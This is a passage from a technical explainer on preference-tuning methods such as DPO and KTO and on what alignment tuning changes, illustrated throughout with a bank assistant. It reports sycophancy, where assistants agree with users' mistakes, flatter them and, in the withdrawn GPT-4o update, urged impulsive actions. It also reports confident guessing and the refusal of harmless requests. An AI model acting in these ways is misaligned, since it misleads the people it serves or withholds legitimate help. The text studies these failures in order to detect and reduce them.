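In the savings example with $\beta=1$, the probability of the published terms rose from 0.1 to 0.40, and $Z$ was 1.83. The right-hand side is $\ln 4+\ln 1.83$, or about 2, which is the published terms' original score.

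$Z$ is still impossible to compute for a real assistant. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and both scores contain the same $\beta\ln Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ leaves each answer with an implied score, $\hat r=\beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $\hat r_c$ for the preferred answer and $\hat r_r$ for the rejected one, the reward model's loss becomes the DPO loss:

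$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma(\hat r_c-\hat r_r)$$

The bank can minimize this directly on its comparisons. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)$ makes the push stronger for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

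### One pair, two outcomes

Suppose the preferred answer to the savings question gives the published terms and the rejected one recommends the share fund. An answer's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, so values around −20 are normal even for short answers. With $\beta=0.1$:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.693 |
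| Preferred answer rises | −19 | −21 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Both answers fall | −22 | −24 | 0.4 | 0.513 |

In the second row, the preferred answer's log-probability rose by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 3, so the margin is $0.1\times(1+3)=0.4$. The published terms are now 2.7 times as likely as before and the recommendation is one-twentieth as likely, which is what the bank wanted.

In the third row, the log-probability of the preferred answer fell by 2 and that of the rejected one fell by 6. The margin is again $0.1\times(-2+6)=0.4$, so the loss is also the same. But the answer with the published terms has become 7.4 times *less* likely. Since all probabilities add up to 1, some other answers must have become more likely, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

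Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, describe an extreme case in which the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The data contain one comparison, which the first answer won. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning would rule this model out, because the reference model never gives the third answer. Real language models give every answer some probability, so this is a limiting case, but it shows how little a single comparison constrains the model.

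### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answers' probability. They found it even when they trained a model on a single prompt, where it had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

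The cause seems to be similarity between the two answers. A language model has a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$, and a step on this pair raises the log-probability of other tokens according to how well their vectors line up with

$$W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$$

"No" and "Never" share a lot, presumably including the negation. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

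The effect also appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each request and trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. The training lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 80.5% to 54.8%.

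The bank could easily build the same dataset by accident. If its assistant already declines to recommend funds most of the time, most sampled pairs will contain two refusals, one slightly more polite than the other.

Razin and colleagues' best remedy was to filter the pairs. For each answer, add up the model's internal vectors across its tokens to get $H_c$ for the preferred answer and $H_r$ for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

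$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

and it takes one pass of the model over the data. In their tests on general preference data, it ranked groups of pairs correctly by how much displacement they caused, while counting the edits between the two texts did not. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding an instruction-tuning term for the preferred answer to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

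But filtering can make the model less helpful. Xu and colleagues used pairs in which each answer was labeled safe or unsafe. Dropping pairs with two unsafe answers raised the model's share of safe answers from 71.8% to 80.8%. Also dropping pairs with two safe answers raised it to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86, because the model had learned from those pairs which safe answers were useful. The bank could instead teach tone with example answers and use its pairs only to contrast following the rule with breaking it.

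It is less clear how much displacement matters outside cases like these. Razin and colleagues suspect it is often harmless in general instruction following, where probability may move to answers that are just as good. Lambert also says its exact effect in practice is not well known. Displacement is easy to monitor, so the bank should plot the preferred answers' log-probability as well as the margin, and count recommendations in newly sampled answers.

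### Variants that change what the bank needs

DPO has dozens of variants, and Lambert thinks the choice among them matters far less than the starting model and the data. A few variants, however, change what data or equipment the bank needs.

**Single labels.** Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on answers that somebody has marked as good or bad, with no need for a second answer to the same prompt. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose model of how people value gains and losses inspired it. With $u=\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the answer, the loss is

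$$\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-u)\big)\ \text{if good},\qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(u-z_0)\big)\ \text{if bad}$$

where $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model. A good answer lowers the loss only by gaining more than this baseline. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for having more of one label than the other.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though Ethayarajh and colleagues made its data by splitting preference pairs into single labels. On one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO raised the score on school mathematics to 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO. In another test, it still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good answers. When they kept only one answer per prompt, KTO won 63% of comparisons with reference answers and DPO won 60%, a gap well within the margin of error.

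If the bank's staff had approved 200 answers and flagged 2,000, the recommended setting would be $\lambda_U=1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller $\lambda_D$ when avoiding bad answers matters most, as it does for the investment rule. Examples that are very far from what the model currently does have little effect in KTO training. This limits the harm from mislabeled examples, but it also means the model learns little from correct examples that are difficult.

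**No reference model.** ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary instruction-tuning loss, so both happen in one stage. SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token and requires the preferred answer to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\ln\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Averaging can change which answer scores higher. If the preferred answer above has 50 tokens and the rejected one 30, the rejected answer has the higher total (−18 against −20), but the preferred answer has the higher average (−0.4 against −0.6). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends SimPO as the default for teams with moderate computing power and reasonable data.

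The bank can also save memory with DPO, which weakens the case for ORPO. The reference model never changes, so the bank can compute its log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model, which according to Lambert cuts DPO's peak memory by about half. The results for ORPO are also mixed. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, it scored 36.5% on school mathematics against DPO's 40.0%, but 47.5% against 44.1% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The bank is starting from an assistant that mostly works and is therefore a good reference model, so it probably shouldn't choose a method that doesn't use one.

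Ordinary DPO learns from answers written before training began, perhaps by another model. Xu and colleagues found that the mismatch between these answers and the model's own greatly hurt results. When DPO started from a model tuned on unrelated instructions, only 55.4% of the resulting answers were safe. Instruction tuning on safe answers from the preference data first raised that to 71.8%. They then had the model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model, ran DPO again and repeated the cycle, using the latest model as the reference each time. The share of safe answers was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. This iterative version again needs a reward model, or a person to label the answers, but it still avoids PPO's value model and constant sampling.

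### DPO against PPO

The first comparison favoured DPO. Later ones that controlled the data more closely, including Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, mostly favoured PPO:

| Comparison | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 6 billion parameters | Summaries GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones | 61% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues, 7 billion | Dialogue, direct wins judged by GPT-4 (28% ties) | 30% | 42% |
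| Xu and colleagues, 7 billion | Safe answers | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, 34 billion | Competition programming problems solved | 0.0% | 22.4% |
| Ivison and colleagues, 13 billion | Average over 11 tests and five datasets | 57.7 | 58.4 |

The quality of the PPO runs may explain part of the disagreement. In Xu and colleagues' first attempt at PPO, the trained model solved 18.0% of a set of introductory programming problems, compared with 38.6% for the model it started from. After they normalized the advantages, enlarged the batches and slowly updated the reference model toward the assistant, PPO reached 44.4%. DPO with fresh answers reached 34.2%, which is better than the first PPO result but worse than the tuned one.

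The task also matters. On competition programming, the DPO model wrote meaningless snippets, and even when trained on fresh answers it solved only 3.2% of problems, compared with 15.2% for the starting model. Most of the bank's answers are much closer to dialogue than to competition programming.

Ivison and colleagues' result is probably the best guide for an ordinary assistant, because they used the same starting model and data for both methods. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but nearly all of that lead came from one dataset of votes by chatbot users, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. Changing the data made a much larger difference than switching from DPO to PPO, since DPO averaged 61.0 with the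 best dataset and 51.5 with the worst.

Developers still use DPO, though seldom as the main tuning method. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert lists Olmo 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among recent models trained with it, and in LFM2's case RLVR follows DPO. He calls DPO a path to a "good/solid model, but not to the best model", and thinks most large labs have the engineers to get better results from other methods.

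### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on the kind of feedback the bank has. Pairs of answers ranked by compliance staff suit DPO, provided that most pairs contrast an answer that follows the rule with one that breaks it. If the bank has only a log of approved and flagged answers, KTO can use it as it is, whereas DPO would need someone to find or write an answer to pair with each one. Where a program can check the answer, as with published penalties, reinforcement learning can use the result directly as the reward.

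Equipment and staffing needs usually favour DPO too. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, training with PPO takes four to eight times the resources of DPO. *Large Language Models* reports that the PPO stage took about 12 times as much computing as instruction tuning for the largest InstructGPT models. GRPO doesn't need a value model but isn't necessarily easy to run. *StatLLaMA* (2026), on a model for statistics, tried GRPO first, found it unstable and complex, and switched to DPO. A common mistake with DPO is choosing the wrong learning rate. A usual value for a model with 8 billion parameters is $5\times10^{-7}$, a twentieth of what OLMo 2 used for instruction tuning, while KTO works best at around $5\times10^{-6}$.

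For a single narrow rule, the bank should therefore instruction-tune on good answers, sample pairs from the resulting model and run DPO once, with the added instruction-tuning term to reduce the risk of displacement. If sampled answers still recommend funds, it should label a fresh batch and run a second round before trying a more complex method. PPO or GRPO is worth the extra effort when the bank needs many rounds and has a reward model it trusts to label them, or when good answers are too varied for a fixed set of pairs to cover.

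## What alignment tuning reliably changes, and what it does not

Whichever method the bank chooses, some results are fairly predictable. Studies that compare models before and after tuning mostly agree that it changes the format and tone of answers, how well a model follows instructions, and whether it refuses plainly harmful requests. They show no dependable effect on gaps in knowledge, social bias or behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The evidence on truthfulness is mixed, partly because "truthfulness" covers several things.

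### The InstructGPT experiment

Much of this pattern was already visible in 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues studied GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. At each size, they compared the base model, the base model with examples in its prompt, a version with instruction tuning only, and versions trained further with PPO. For the version they called InstructGPT, they mixed some ordinary pretraining into PPO to limit drops in performance on other tasks. Labellers judged the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training.

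Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the example prompt in 71%. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the largest model with PPO took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

The comparison could have favoured InstructGPT because its reward model had learned from the same labellers who judged the comparison, and because customers had written many of the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models. But contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

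Labellers also found InstructGPT more suitable than GPT-3 as a customer assistant and better at keeping to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. In tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The bank's assistant does this kind of task when it answers from published terms. Roughly halving the error rate was an improvement, but a bank could not accept invented details in about one in five answers.

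The results on toxic language depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic output, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Tuning had apparently made the model better at following the prompt, even when the request was harmful.

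Alignment tuning did not reduce bias in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in a way that can reveal a stereotype, and measured how evenly the model divided its probability between them. InstructGPT's split was no more even than GPT-3's, and it became more uneven when the model was told to be respectful. The team found no clear pattern in which sentences the model favoured. It seemed more certain in general, whether or not the likelier sentence was the stereotyped one.

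### What each stage adds

Three fully open projects have published scores after each stage of post-training, which makes it easier to see where the changes come from. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 put DPO before reinforcement learning, while the Swiss project described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) put it after. This difference helps separate the effect of a method from the effect of its place in the sequence. The scores below are percentages in the order of training, where SFT is instruction tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. The teams ran their tests differently, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

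| Test | Tülu 3 8B: SFT → DPO → RL | Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct: SFT → DPO → RL | Apertus 1.5 70B: SFT → RL → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 83.5 → 90.8 → 89.8 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 22.6 → 25.9 → 59.4 |
| Safety, average of several tests | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 | – |
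| Mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 38.0 → 45.8 → 52.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 75.1 → 72.0 → 77.2 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | – |

The clearest effect is on chat quality, where DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 21 to 34 points in all three models, whether it came before or after reinforcement learning. But a language model judges the answers in AlpacaEval, so part of the gain may reflect style. On the largest Apertus model, DPO also roughly doubled the average length of chat answers, from 253 to 495 tokens.

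Instruction following improved in all three models, but not always at the same training stage. Reinforcement learning raised IFEval scores by 7.3 points in the large Apertus model and 5.6 in the small one, while most of the gain in the small Tülu 3 model came from DPO. The choice of training prompts also mattered. When Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on checkable instructions alone, higher IFEval scores went with lower chat scores. Mixing in other prompts, including chat prompts whose answers were graded by a model, kept both scores high.

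Mathematics performance improved at nearly every stage, as expected given its large share of the training data, but DPO does not reliably produce that gain. Lambert and colleagues report that the MATH score of the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% to 59.9% after DPO and then rose to 67.3% after reinforcement learning.

### Refusing plainly harmful requests

Most of the change in refusals comes from instruction tuning. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that base models almost never refused, while their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably but also refused some harmless requests. The change can be large. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the first OLMo model's score on a test of toxic output, where lower is better, fell from 81.4 to 14.4 after instruction tuning and to 1.7 after DPO.

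Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through their stages. They sent each version harmful requests and had another model judge whether the final answer gave real help. These are the shares of unsafe answers on two sets of requests:

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
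| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after instruction tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

DPO raised the unsafe share in both the Instruct and the Think models. The safety averages for Tülu 3 and the larger Olmo 3 model were also highest right after instruction tuning. One possible reason is the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found when both answers in a pair were refusals. The later losses are small compared with the gain from instruction tuning.

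Post-training doesn't automatically produce refusals, either. Latif and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. On SORRY-Bench, 10.3% of responses were unsafe for the version trained on instruction following and 55.7% for the version trained on general prompts, a higher share than the base model's. The training data differed in several ways, so it is hard to say what caused the gap, but the choice of data clearly matters.

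A well-tuned model can be less safe in one mode than in another. Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes and found that turning reasoning on, with the same weights, raised the share of unsafe responses at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. The smallest increase, in the largest model, could have been due to chance. If the bank plans to switch reasoning on for difficult questions, it should test refusals in that mode.

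These tests all use requests that almost any developer would want a model to refuse. A question about where to invest savings is reasonable in most settings, so a good score on SORRY-Bench is almost no evidence that the assistant will follow the bank's investment rule.

### Missing knowledge

Scores on PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects, hardly rose in the open projects. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 48.6% after instruction tuning and 46.5% at the end of tuning. The small Olmo 3 Instruct model's score rose from 16.5% to 20.7%, then fell to 14.1%. Tuning on more than a million examples and preference pairs did not reliably add facts that Tülu 3 had not learned in pretraining.

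Alignment tuning can still raise scores on exam questions. The first OLMo base model scored 28.3% on MMLU, where each question has four options and guessing gives 25%. After instruction tuning it scored 47.3%. Part of that gain probably comes from the model learning how to answer such questions. A stronger base model has less to gain this way. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average on multiple-choice exams of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. Scores on individual exams changed much more, with a chemistry test rising from 51.7% to 63.3% and SAT mathematics falling from 91.4% to 86.2%.

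Tuning can make a model start or stop using information it already represents. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this in six base models and their tuned versions. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a property from a model's internal state, then compared the probes' readings with the model's own answers. One test used true and false statements, some negated. The probes identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly. Post-training corrected their answers.

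Post-training made the models' answers worse on average when the question was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes could again separate the two kinds of text well, but the models often got the order backwards, treating human texts as more likely than AI texts to be AI-written.

The bank's assistant may give a wrong answer even when it has the information. If it misstates a penalty that appears in its prompt, more examples of reading the terms may help.

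### Bias and unfamiliar situations

Later results on bias are less discouraging than InstructGPT's but uneven. Apertus 1.5 includes BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions about people. DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 68.1% to 80.5%, but the 8-billion-parameter model's only from 67.4% to 67.8%. The two models had somewhat different preference data, so size may not be the reason. A bank that needs a model to treat customers fairly can't assume it will just because the developer did preference tuning.

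It is also hard to predict how far a trained behaviour will carry over to new kinds of request. InstructGPT often followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although its tuning data was over 96% English and contained little code. But it sometimes replied in English to a French request, and it handled false premises badly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that the sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few such questions.

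A customer might similarly ask why the bank recommends its share fund for retirement. An assistant that has learned only to decline requests for recommendations may accept that the bank does recommend the fund and give reasons.

Recent models still have trouble with unfamiliar instructions. IFBench is like IFEval but uses kinds of constraint that the Olmo 3 team had not trained on. The final Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct model scored 88.8% on IFEval and 39.7% on IFBench. More training can narrow this gap: extra weeks of reinforcement learning raised the reasoning version of the same size from 47.6% to 68.1% on IFBench and from 89.0% to 93.8% on IFEval.

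Training can even make a model worse at unfamiliar cases. Laubrock added 2,000 labelled news texts to a model's tuning data to teach it to recognize AI writing. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it began to rate human chat messages as more AI-like than those written by AI. It had apparently learned a cue that works for news but misleads in chats. All the labels were correct, so checking the training data would not have revealed the problem. If the bank builds its examples from letters and emails, it needs a separate test on chat.

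### Truthfulness and calibration

Tuning often reduces made-up content in answers that should rely on a supplied text, as with InstructGPT, and the repetition of popular misconceptions, which TruthfulQA measures. On TruthfulQA, the first OLMo model's score rose from 31.6 to 41.2 after instruction tuning and to 52.0 after DPO, and the large Tülu 3 model gained 12 points from DPO. InstructGPT's gains on the test were smaller, and its 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than GPT-3. Neither improvement means that a model can detect when it lacks the information to answer.

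That ability depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups $b$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the average calibration error is 0.1.

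Pretraining favours calibration because of its loss. Imagine that, given everything the model has learned, £40 is the right penalty with a probability of 70% and £50 with a probability of 30%. If the model gives £40 a probability of $q$, its expected loss is

$$-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q=0.7$, the true probability. Now suppose reinforcement learning pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

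$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The best policy is always to answer £40. A KL penalty softens this, but perhaps not by much. With a reference probability of 70% and $\beta=0.1$, the formula for the best possible model gives £40 odds of $\tfrac{0.7}{0.3}e^{4}$, or about 127 to 1. The model would then state £40 with 99% confidence and still be wrong 30% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general theory. The theory predicts that, after pretraining or instruction tuning, models will be calibrated on questions like those in their training data. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but doesn't rule it out.

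RLHF left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged but made its confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's results as evidence that tuning can hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper also reports that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

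By contrast, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration and that RLHF afterwards added little further damage. This need not contradict the theory, since the damage was greater with poorly distributed synthetic data.

A tuned model may retain information about its confidence in a distorted form. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an RLHF model that looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted its temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. With two possible answers, that setting turns 99% confidence in one of them into 86%. The researchers warned that heavier training might do damage that this adjustment can't repair. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language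 Models* (2025) improved the calibration of models tuned with DPO through a further round of tuning designed for that purpose.

### Why tuned models guess

A poorly calibrated model could still answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low, but training and testing often don't reward this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than a blank earns. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several widely used tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who use such scores to choose between training runs will tend to keep the models that guess.

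A different scoring rule changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and "I don't know" scores zero, answering pays on average only when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p-c(1-p)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The bank could use this rule in both its reward and its tests, deducting far more points for misstating a penalty than for referring the question to staff.

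Human judgements can make a model sound more confident or more hesitant. Annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers, and a reward model learns that preference. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward humility, and InstructGPT then sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

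When the bank compares suppliers' models, it can measure how often each one guesses. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or declined. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so the bank should read the rate together with accuracy.

Customers see only the wording of an answer, which is a weak guide to whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, so removing the hedged answers would still have left most of the errors.

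The same study included questions that left out necessary context, such as which person or place the user meant. Models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted. A customer who asks about "the penalty" without naming an account leaves out the same kind of context. The bank should include such questions in its tests and count a correct figure for the wrong account as an error.

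## Side effects and how to detect them

Alignment tuning also changes behaviour that nobody set out to change. Preference training rewards whatever the preferred answers have in common, which can include length, stock phrases and agreement with the customer. The bank should test for these side effects before and after tuning: sycophancy, long or heavily formatted answers, loss of variety, refusal of harmless requests, and loss of other abilities.

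### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them. If a customer writes, "I can close my fixed-term account early for free, can't I?", a sycophantic model says yes even when there is a fee.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To look for the cause, the team used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data for 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's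 chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

Some agreement is deserved, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three sets of human comparisons. Overall, the more agreeable answer was preferred more often than it was rejected, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries. Whether people reward flattery therefore depends on who compares the answers and what the questions are.

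A small preference for agreement can still have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the change from the formula for the best possible model. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the customer's mistake scores $r_1$ and every answer that corrects it scores $r_0$. Then

$$\text{odds of agreeing after}=\text{odds before}\times e^{(r_1-r_0)/\beta}$$

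With a score gap of 0.5 and $\beta=0.5$, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 2.7. If the reference model agreed 30% of the time, tuning raises that rate to 54%, but it would raise a rate of 1% to only 2.7%. The bank therefore has a good reason to teach corrections by instruction tuning before preference tuning.

This also gives the bank a test to run before training. For each question that contained a user's mistake, Shapira's team had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

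The best way to measure inappropriate agreement after training is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a customer's mistaken belief, and compare accuracy. The test should also include customers who are right, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would pass. If the assistant receives customer details in its prompt, the test should include them too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

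### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT sycophantic, despite having tested it extensively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

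The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment and did not come from an experiment that isolated each change.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the few users in a live trial seemed to like the model. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The live trial was a poor check on the new reward because thumbs-up ratings counted towards both. A bank would have the same problem if it used customer satisfaction both to train a model and to approve it. The warning sign is rising ratings with falling accuracy on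 questions that contain a mistake. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

### Reducing sycophancy

There is little evidence yet that changing the reward works well against sycophancy. Shapira's team proposes subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that this is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of such agreement.

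*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model could score correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. The team tried to correct the models directly by removing the part of their internal state associated with agreement, but could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

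If the bank uses a model as judge, it should read the judge's rubric. Bhattacharjee's team asked Claude for rubrics on pleasant-sounding values, and the one for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. They trained a small Llama model on 20 such rubrics and on their opposites. The wording had a consistent but modest effect, with inappropriate agreement averaging 39.9% for the original rubrics and 36.9% for their opposites.

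Training on better examples has more direct support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks but not the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model.

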